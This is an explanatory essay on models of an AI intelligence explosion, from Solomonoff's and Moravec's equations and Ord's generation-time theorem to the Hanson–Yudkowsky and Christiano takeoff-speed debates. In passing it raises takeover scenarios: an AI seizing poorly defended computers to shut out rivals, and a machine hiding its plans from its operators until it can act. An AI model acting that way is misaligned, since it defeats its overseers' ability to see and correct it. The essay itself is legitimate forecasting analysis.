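- dc/dt = R·x. The computer science community, c, grows at a rate equal to yearly spending on AI, R, times the computing power that a dollar buys, x.
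- d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c. The percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff's model sets the size of the initial human community at c = 1. A community of that size doubles computing power per dollar every four years, a continuous growth rate of 0.173 per year, and a community twice as large would double it every two years. Solomonoff combined the equations into dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1), where R represents spending. Because growth depends on the square of c, any positive amount of spending makes c infinite in a finite time.

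If one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy artificial scientists equal to the whole human community, the limit comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because progress toward the limit depends mostly on falling prices.

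Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. He expected the price of all 10,000 to fall to $100 million in forty years. If people then spent $10 million a year, his equations would reach infinity in 11 years. He did not believe the infinity was real, and wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and compared the result to a century of inventions arriving in one year.

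He also identified the weakest part of the model, the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Its price had fallen that way only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The loop also requires machines that can do useful research on machines, and early attempts to build them had failed. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

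### A floor under the doubling time

The last column of the table shows the simplified example with a minimum doubling time of three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a faster chip, however quickly the researchers design it. The first four doublings happen as before. After that, every doubling takes three months, so chip speed grows exponentially, by a factor of sixteen each year, and never becomes infinite.

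With a three-month floor on the doubling time, chips are still about 537 million times as fast after ten years as at the start. With a one-year floor they are 512 times as fast, and if every doubling had taken the original two years they would be 32 times as fast. Any floor prevents speed from reaching infinity in a finite time, but lowering it from a year to three months multiplies the ten-year result by about a million. For most practical purposes, the length of the floor matters more than whether the idealised equation reaches infinity.

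### How little acceleration is enough

Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Vinge had cited, tried several versions of the loop. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. He compared three cases:

- People do all the research at a steady pace. Knowledge grows steadily and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.
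- Computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed reaches a vertical limit.
- People keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. Speed follows Moore's law at first, then bends upwards to a vertical limit.

Moravec thought the third case was the most realistic. It gives very little warning, and people would have good reason to trust the historical trend until very late. If Moore's law doubles speed every two years, then almost nine years before the limit, computers are only about 5% faster than the trend predicts. They don't match people's contribution to research until two years before the limit, and even then they are only twice as fast as the trend predicts.

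Moravec considered the first assumption "surely too optimistic". It would hold if discoveries were independent, so that a better algorithm, a better circuit and a smaller transistor each doubled the benefit of the others. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and found that the vertical limit was hard to remove. There was no limit if total computing power was proportional to knowledge, but there was one if power grew with the square of knowledge. That could happen if more knowledge made each computer more powerful and also increased the number of computers.

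Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored the range between these two cases with the equation dx/dt = x^p, where x is the quantity that feeds its own growth. If p is 1, x grows exponentially. If p is even slightly above 1, x becomes infinite in a finite time. If x starts by growing at 10% a year, it becomes infinite after 10 years when p is 2, after 100 years when p is 1.1, and after 1,000 years when p is 1.01. In the last case, doubling x raises its growth rate only from 10% to about 10.07%.

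This result is mathematically striking but of little use for predicting what will happen in practice. If acceleration is barely detectable, the equation has to hold for a thousand years before anything dramatic happens.

On a mailing list in late 1999, Hal Finney, who had posted similar equations, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant complained that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Economists who model automated AI research now include both effects Finney expected, which lower the exponent and can bring it below 1.

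### Kurzweil's curve without a vertical limit

Moravec also found an equation, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), in which x grows faster than exponentially but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. The growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of x grows exponentially, so the number of digits in x doubles at roughly regular intervals. If the factor in brackets is squared, x again becomes infinite in a finite time.

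Kurzweil preferred a doubly exponential curve when he discussed the equations with Vinge and Moravec in 2003. Sandberg quotes him as reasoning that the Internet's value to each user grew only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users was proportional to n log n. He saw no similar theoretical reason to raise knowledge to a power greater than 1. Ord quotes another of his reasons, that it is hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

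The argument from a finite world also counts against Kurzweil's own curve. A quantity that follows Moravec's doubly exponential equation and starts by doubling every two years grows by a factor of 10^64 in less than fifteen years, while the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Neither curve can describe a physical quantity for long, so physical limits do not show which fits better while growth lasts.

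Kurzweil had derived a doubly exponential curve in a different way in 2001. He assumed that knowledge and technology improve each other while the resources for computing grow exponentially and independently. Sandberg asks why greater knowledge would not also increase those resources, for example by making the economy richer. If it did, the curve would again reach infinity in a finite time.

### The wider family of models

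In the same survey, Sandberg compares these equations with models of economies, populations and cities. He finds that vertical limits are common wherever growth has increasing returns, meaning that doubling a quantity more than doubles its rate of growth. Several feedbacks can also combine to produce a vertical limit. In one economic model, capital and knowledge each help create more of the other, and growth can become explosive even if the population is constant and neither feedback would be strong enough alone.

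The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen assumed from the start that, in any plausible history, knowledge neither becomes infinite at a finite future date nor was zero at a finite past date. In the equation they considered, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of its current level. Only an exponent of exactly 1 satisfies both conditions, so they concluded that growth must be exponential. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time, because a factor it neglects may later become dominant.

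A model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues includes such a factor. Larger cities produce more per person, so while resources last, growth accelerates towards a point where the curve would become vertical. When resources run short, the city declines unless people find an innovation that raises the limit on resources. Growth then resumes, but each cycle is shorter than the last, so people must innovate ever faster to keep postponing the crisis.

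Growth can also be very fast without a loop of self-improvement. In a model by Hanson, machines become cheap enough to replace human workers, and manufacturers can build new ones much faster than people can raise children. The economy then doubles in months, even though Hanson did not assume that growth would speed up technological progress.

Sandberg concludes that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, but he notes a "lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Most of these equations describe knowledge, money, people or computing power, so applying them to Good's argument requires assuming that intelligence behaves similarly. Ord makes much the same complaint about recent economic models, which usually measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. He says they describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion in which AI workers become far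 more numerous but no more able. That may be a lower bound on what would happen if AI also became more intelligent.

### Ord's test for a vertical limit

Ord's paper, from August 2026, starts with the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, where A is AI capability and k and p are constants. Capability grows at a constant rate if p is 0 and exponentially if p is 1. If p is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates but is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

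An equation of this form leaves out an important possibility, since it has a vertical limit whenever it gives growth faster than exponential. Ord therefore replaces the power of A with any function f(A). The time needed for a small gain in capability is the size of the gain divided by the current speed of growth, f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the present level of A to infinity.

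There is a vertical limit if this total is finite, provided f(A) stays positive so that growth never stalls. The table gives the time each doubling takes for three choices of f, with capability starting at 2.

| Speed of growth, f(A) | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | Total for all doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | infinite |
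| A² | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.5 |

If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Growth is then doubly exponential, the form Kurzweil preferred.

Ord suggests how this equation might arise. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, then total progress is proportional to A log A. This is close to Kurzweil's argument about networks. Ord admits that in such equations the range between exponential growth and growth with a vertical asymptote is narrow, and that a slight tendency for ideas to become harder to find could push growth out of that range.

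### Generation time

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, with each improvement speeding up research immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter much, but an AI system may need months to help build its successor. Ord calls this interval the generation time.

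If capability improves only at fixed intervals, it cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much each generation improves on the last. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead add A² only at the end of each year, capability reaches 2 after one year and then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the following years. This growth is roughly doubly exponential, but capability is finite after every step, and only finitely many steps happen by any given date.

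A vertical limit is possible if the generations themselves get shorter. Ord proves that it occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote paradoxes about dividing a distance into infinitely many parts.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue forever.

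If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many improvements can happen before any date, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot make capability infinite. If capability has a ceiling, it stays finite even after infinitely many generations. But if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many generations happen by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

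Solomonoff's simplified loop satisfies both conditions, because each generation of chips takes half as long as the one before. Even a constant gain of 1 in capability per generation is enough, if the generation times shrink quickly.

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In one, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. There is no vertical limit, because the generation times shrink too slowly. In the other, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a vertical limit after about 100 units of time.

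The first case is nevertheless far more explosive for anyone living through it. If A starts at 1, it passes 10^600 after four generations, or about two units of time. In the second case, capability has risen by only a little over 400 after 99 units. Ord's theorem correctly identifies which process reaches infinity, but not which would be dangerous first.

Generation time also differs from doubling time. If each generation takes a year but multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from a year to six months to three months. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but there is no vertical limit because every generation still takes a year. A falling doubling time is therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of a vertical limit.

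The result also holds when improvement is continuous. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied continuous growth with a fixed delay before each improvement affects research. They proved that any such delay, however short, prevents a vertical limit in their model and leaves growth doubly exponential.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a related limit on how far extra computing power or more researchers can speed up self-improvement. His model compares how much a small gain in AI ability helps later research with how much harder that research becomes. If the ratio is above 1, gains build on themselves, like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's comparison. If the ratio is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of a gain can at most double every six months, whatever the resources. To go faster, developers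 would have to shorten the cycle or raise the ratio.

### How short a generation can get

The generation time depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the feedback loops by their delays. Software has the shortest delay because developers only have to train new models, and chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. In Ord's examples, a generation can take decades if it requires a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines, or seconds if an agent is rewriting the instructions and tools around it.

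Ord doubts that the loop that takes seconds could produce large gains, though it might seem able to satisfy the Zeno condition. An agent that repeatedly improves its tools without changing the underlying model will probably run out of useful improvements. The larger gains come from slower work, and each kind of work is likely to have some minimum duration. Ord therefore thinks an explosion is more likely to take the form of growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

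He describes how one might unfold if the generation time falls to a minimum while each generation improves capability by a constant factor:

- Before AI contributes much, human research produces exponential growth.
- As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth is faster than exponential.
- Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
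- As capability nears a ceiling, growth slows and the curve levels off.

Suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the last. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The second phase then lasts 24 generations, or just over nine years, and raises capability almost 17,000-fold. In the third phase, capability grows about 130-fold every year. The idealised equation has no minimum, so it matches this example for the first nine years but fails in the tenth, when it predicts that capability will grow without limit.

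An intelligence explosion might stop well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Ord points out that it could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. He thinks people who assume an explosion must end in near-perfect reasoning may therefore misjudge the machines it produces.

### When the measure creates the infinity

Some vertical limits depend more on the unit of measurement than on the machine. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose an AI system makes one error every ten hours, or 0.1 errors an hour, and its developers lower this rate by 0.01 each year.

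| Year | Errors per hour | Average hours between errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | infinite |

The last column has a vertical asymptote at year 10, and its curve has the same shape as that of Solomonoff's chip speeds. But all the system did was improve steadily at one kind of task until it stopped making mistakes. Ord compares this to a mistake physicists once made about black holes. Their equations seemed to contain an infinity at the event horizon, and it took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

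Ord applies the warning to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. If a system's time horizon went to infinity, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly, lack creativity or fail at harder tasks. A longer time horizon also may not make the next generation of systems arrive sooner, because it measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

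The choice between a measure and its logarithm matters less here, because if either grows without bound as a particular time approaches, so does the other. Exponential growth, however, becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, cited the nearly linear rise of chess programs' Elo ratings over more than thirty years as evidence against Good's explosion, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, which weakens this argument just as it weakens Thorstad's.

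### Which early claims survive

Good's argument holds as a conditional claim that machine capability can grow faster than exponentially for a while if each machine can improve enough on its predecessor, and soon enough. Either condition could fail, so his word "unquestionably" is too strong. An explosion in his 1962 sense, a great jump in the speed of science, is easier to defend. Ord notes that if AI merely made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, which could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same.

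Vinge wrote in 1993 that progress would create more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", but the time between generations can shrink only until it reaches a minimum. Moravec's result that any exponent above 1 makes growth infinite in a finite time is correct for continuous feedback. If the generation time is fixed, the same exponents usually produce Kurzweil's doubly exponential growth instead. This makes Kurzweil's preferred curve more plausible than it looked in 2003, though he did not give this reason for it.

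A vertical limit is still hard to forecast. Whether one exists depends on the whole future course of growth, so measurements over a limited period cannot establish it without assumptions about the rest. Ord describes a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical limit.

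Even simple acceleration may be hard to recognise in time. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell such acceleration from steady exponential growth, if improvements arrive at random times. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, and the growth rate is proportional to capability to the power 1.39 (their illustrative value), their formula gives about 29 improvements for an error rate of 5%. This assumes the observer knows the starting pace and exactly how much acceleration to look for. By then, capability would have risen about sixteenfold, and about two-thirds of the expected time until the model predicts infinite capability would have passed.

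## The dispute over a fast or slow takeoff

Good and Vinge both expected machines to go quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition that later writers call the takeoff. At first, neither treated its speed as a separate question. It became one in September 1998, during the email debate about Vinge's ideas. Most of the argument since then has been between people who agree that machines will improve machines but disagree about how quickly.

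### Vinge's bet and Hanson's objection

In the message that reduced his thesis to two claims, Vinge also listed three broad possibilities for planning purposes: no singularity (or none that anyone would recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He gave no durations. Later writers usually call a takeoff hard or fast if it lasts hours to months, and soft or slow if it lasts years or more. Vinge then ranked some specific outcomes from most to least likely, though he called betting on them "really foolish":

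1. A very hard takeoff in "fine-grained" distributed systems.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", a gentle takeoff in which people and their machines gradually merge into something like a single organism.

The most sudden outcome therefore ranked first, no event at all second, and the gradual routes below both. That order makes sense if software is the main obstacle. People might never overcome it, but if they did, they would probably already have more than enough hardware, and the new minds could improve very quickly.

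Hanson had challenged the argument for a fast takeoff on 7 September. He took Vinge's analogy with natural selection to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He saw two problems with this idea if progress is measured by economic growth. Growth rose enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Growth then hardly rose as computer processors became vastly faster.

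Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, since their total power was far below that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even if total computing power set the pace, its existing growth rate implied that the economy would double about every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Hanson's first point shows that something other than thinking speed can drive growth, but not that a huge increase in thinking speed would have little effect. His second point is weaker, because when a computer speeds up only the calculations, people still have to do the rest of the work. Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure, since laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put to use.

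### One project or a whole economy

Hanson complained in 1998 that Yudkowsky's case relied on a few big wins, whereas experience with AI suggested that progress came from many little insights. They resumed the argument ten years later in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

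Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to build better tools, and keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By Hanson's account, few people have had a better start on such a plan. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much,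 because tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He stressed what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its own further work or changes how it is built. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would change the designer. He thought this kind of advantage explained why human brains, unlike Engelbart, took over the world.

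Engelbart's failure is good evidence that tools that help make tools do not guarantee a takeover, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that does the research itself. Yudkowsky's example also has a weakness, because no single human took over the world. Humans did it as a species whose members copied one another's discoveries, which is close to how Hanson expected AI to develop.

Hanson also listed conditions that would widen or narrow the gap between the best project and its rivals. The gap widens if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if rivals can copy the leader, share its standards or sell it parts it needs. The pioneers of farming and industry gained much less of an advantage than those of earlier breakthroughs, and Hanson attributed this mainly to information becoming harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky accepted the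 list but added that, while many people can use the same idea, an AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep others from using them.

Yudkowsky kept Good's idea of a machine whose successors surpass everyone. Hanson still expected that machines could speed up growth enormously, as farming and industry had, but dropped the idea that a single machine would do it. Neither relied on the steady improvement in hardware that Vinge had used to calculate his date.

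### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much additional thinking a machine would gain by using its existing thinking to become larger, faster or better designed. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and distinguished it from a general speedup of the economy, which could happen without any machine becoming smarter than people.

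He also filled in the details of his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. In the first self-sustaining reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The speed of growth depends as much on the delay as on the number of new neutrons, and it depends in the same way on the generation times that Ord later studied.

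Yudkowsky described three positions, using k for the return:

- Intelligence fizzle (k below 1). Each gain costs exponentially more effort than the last, so reinvestment soon stops helping. If work worth 1,000 units returns its natural logarithm, the machine gets back 6.908 units. Adding these to the next attempt raises the return only to 6.915.
- Intelligence combustion (k slightly above 1). AI gradually takes over a growing share of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up. No single system contributes more than a tiny part of the total.
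- Intelligence explosion (k well above 1, with short delays). One system improves itself by rewriting its software or getting more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new factories.

Yudkowsky attributed the middle position to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. That position still predicts a large change, since the economy in Hanson's own model doubles in months.

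For the third position, Yudkowsky argued from human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take even ten times as long. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It counts against the fizzle because it suggests that, on at least one path to human intelligence, further improvement did not become prohibitively hard. It gives little indication of how hard improvement is above the human level, or for engineers who work differently from natural selection.

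Yudkowsky's other argument was that people have achieved centuries of compound growth without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could make such changes to itself, so its growth should be faster. This argument gives a reason to expect faster growth but no way to calculate how much faster. Yudkowsky treated the size of the return on such changes as an open problem, and urged each side to write down the returns it assumed so that they could be tested against historical evidence. Economists have since built models of these returns with estimated parameters.

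### Bostrom's rate formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated the speed of the takeoff from its date. He asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one, whenever the first arrived. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, he called the takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. His formula for the speed is:

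Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Before the system can do much research, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system becomes the main source of its own improvement.

Bostrom gave no units, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a machine's intelligence starts at 1. Outside researchers always supply 1 unit of effort, and the machine supplies effort equal to its intelligence, so it starts at crossover. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so intelligence initially rises by 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 a year. The table shows what happens if recalcitrance rises in proportion to total effort, stays at 10, or falls in inverse proportion to total effort.

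| Year | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 19 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.4 | no value |
| 20 | 5 | 13.8 | no value |
| 30 | 7 | 39.2 | no value |

In the first case, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing effort, so intelligence rises in a straight line even though the machine is improving itself. In the second, growth approaches an exponential, and in the third, intelligence increases without bound as year 10 approaches. All three start at the same pace, so an observer could not tell from the pace at crossover which one was under way.

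The formula is true by definition, so the dispute is over how recalcitrance changes. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, showed that recalcitrance which rises steadily with intelligence leads to linear growth, and complained that Bostrom had not considered this possibility. That is not quite fair, because Bostrom expected diminishing returns from better diets, drugs and organisations, and eventually from software copies of human brains. But he thought recalcitrance might well be low for AI, and he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

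Benthall argued that a machine could not improve its predictions much by redesigning itself. Its reasoning cannot be better than perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to get more evidence from the outside world. These limits are real, but a machine could far surpass people well before it reached the first two, so the need for evidence is a better reason to expect delay.

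*Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and places the weakest one before crossover, the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. The argument needs either explosive growth while people are still doing most of the work, or a crossover close to human level. An example about Google shows how far away crossover can be. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on web searches, a 10% faster search engine speeds up their next improvement by only about 0.05%. This feedback wouldn't matter much until Google supplied most of what its own staff use.

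Bostrom also thought a human-level machine might make some easy gains at once, for example by reading the whole internet or running on much more hardware. One commenter on the guide objected that developers would already have used these resources to get the machine to human level. Language model developers have largely done so, training their models on much of the internet long before the models matched people at most work.

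More effort may not produce proportionately more progress either. The guide compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how the technology improved, and notes surprisingly little relation between them. This is a single example, but it bears on Bostrom's argument, which depends on extra effort having a large effect.

Bostrom kept Good's feedback loop but had it start at crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He also kept Vinge's distinction between hard and soft takeoffs and specified how long each kind would take. He dropped Good's certainty and Vinge's thirty-year forecast.

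### A slow takeoff that is still very fast

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in modern economic history. Hanson had thought that a two-year doubling, which is faster still, might be too slow for Vinge.

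Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would speed up growth almost as much.
3. The world will therefore be changing very quickly before the most powerful AI arrives.

He thought an intelligence explosion was very likely and that the whole process would take only a few years. But he rejected Good's 1959 idea that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was close to some critical size.

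Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay. Yudkowsky accepted the first step in some sense but called the second "massively invalid", because a system can contain nearly all of its successor's technology and have almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain, yet they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Obstacles outside the machine can also limit its effect. If a vaccine already takes only a day to design and regulators take months to approve it, designing it in an hour saves almost no time. A machine that could hide most of its plans from its operators would also have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting.

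Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, he said, and people usually improve a technology fairly smoothly in the respects they are working on. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once.

Christiano's answer is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the leap from chimpanzees to humans, though it does not rule out that someone will stumble on a similar leap in machine design. Yudkowsky's examples show that such leaps can happen, but not that they are common enough to expect one in AI.

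Measuring takeoff by output also has a problem. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI can perfectly replace human workers, total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. Suppose people always produce 100 units and AI output quadruples every year. When AI produces 50 units, total output is 150, and a year later it is 300. But four years before it reached 150, it was just over 100. Total output therefore doubles in one year before it has ever doubled over four years, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though the growth rate of AI output never changed.

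AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked the definition against estimates of past world output by asking whether every doubling had followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. The researchers found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, so this is weak evidence that an economy can skip the intermediate stage.

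### How often technologies jump

Christiano's argument makes smooth progress the default. For the larger study in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, researchers examined how often past technologies departed from smooth progress, using 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it gained 100 years' progress in five and was 95 years ahead of schedule.

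| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years | Jumps of at least 100 years that clearly broke the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 (53%) | 15 of 38 (39%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last column. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these events, the most dramatic of which was the arrival of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

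The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32% is roughly an upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those passed the stricter test, the share would be 8%.

Some of the jumps support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes improved fairly steadily after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, averaged around four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by centuries of progress at the earlier rate because planes had been getting faster for years before they could make the trip.

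The size of other jumps depends on which curve the researchers extended. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not continue along that curve, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

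The jumps were also concentrated in features such as size, which were often not the product's main purpose. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are really trying to improve, though Grace left that question open. In the study's two AI trends, chess programs made no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition by a wide margin. But the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data, and the study did not include Go, where Yudkowsky says the program AlphaGo broke the trend.

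The study therefore gives moderate support to smooth progress as a starting assumption, though Grace came to think large jumps were more common than she had believed. It cannot settle how feedback would affect progress, because none of these technologies did research on its own successor. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that pattern holds for AI, a sudden advance would more likely be the start of a faster trend than an isolated leap.

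### Where the predictions differ

Yudkowsky's forecast combines a sudden takeoff with a single dominant system. Hanson disputed mainly the dominance of one system, and Christiano mainly the suddenness. The positions lead to different expectations about several things that people could observe:

| Observation | Sudden takeoff in one system | Gradual takeoff across the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
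| World output before far superhuman AI | Stays near its trend | Doubles within four years |
| The last systems before it | Have little economic effect | Earn trillions of dollars a year |
| The leading project's advantage | Grows as the system improves itself | Stays small as rivals copy and trade |
| Main source of improvements | The system's own redesign | Many outside contributors |

Christiano could be right on some questions and Yudkowsky on others. One company could pull far ahead of its rivals during a boom that lasts several years, which would favour Christiano on output and Yudkowsky on concentration.

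Fast and slow takeoffs would also require different kinds of preparation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that people facing a sudden takeoff would need to have safety methods ready beforehand, because they would have no chance to learn by trial and error. In a gradual takeoff they would get warnings and could correct some mistakes, but competition between companies and governments would make the outcome hard for anyone to control. Even a gradual takeoff might not give them long to learn. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

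World output is the clearest test, though it could refute Yudkowsky's view more easily than Christiano's. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, so he would be wrong if it doubled in four years while AI was not yet far superhuman. Ordinary growth is much weaker evidence, because Christiano also expects it until a few years before the end of the process. The size of the leading project's advantage, and how much of its progress comes from its own AI, could provide evidence earlier.

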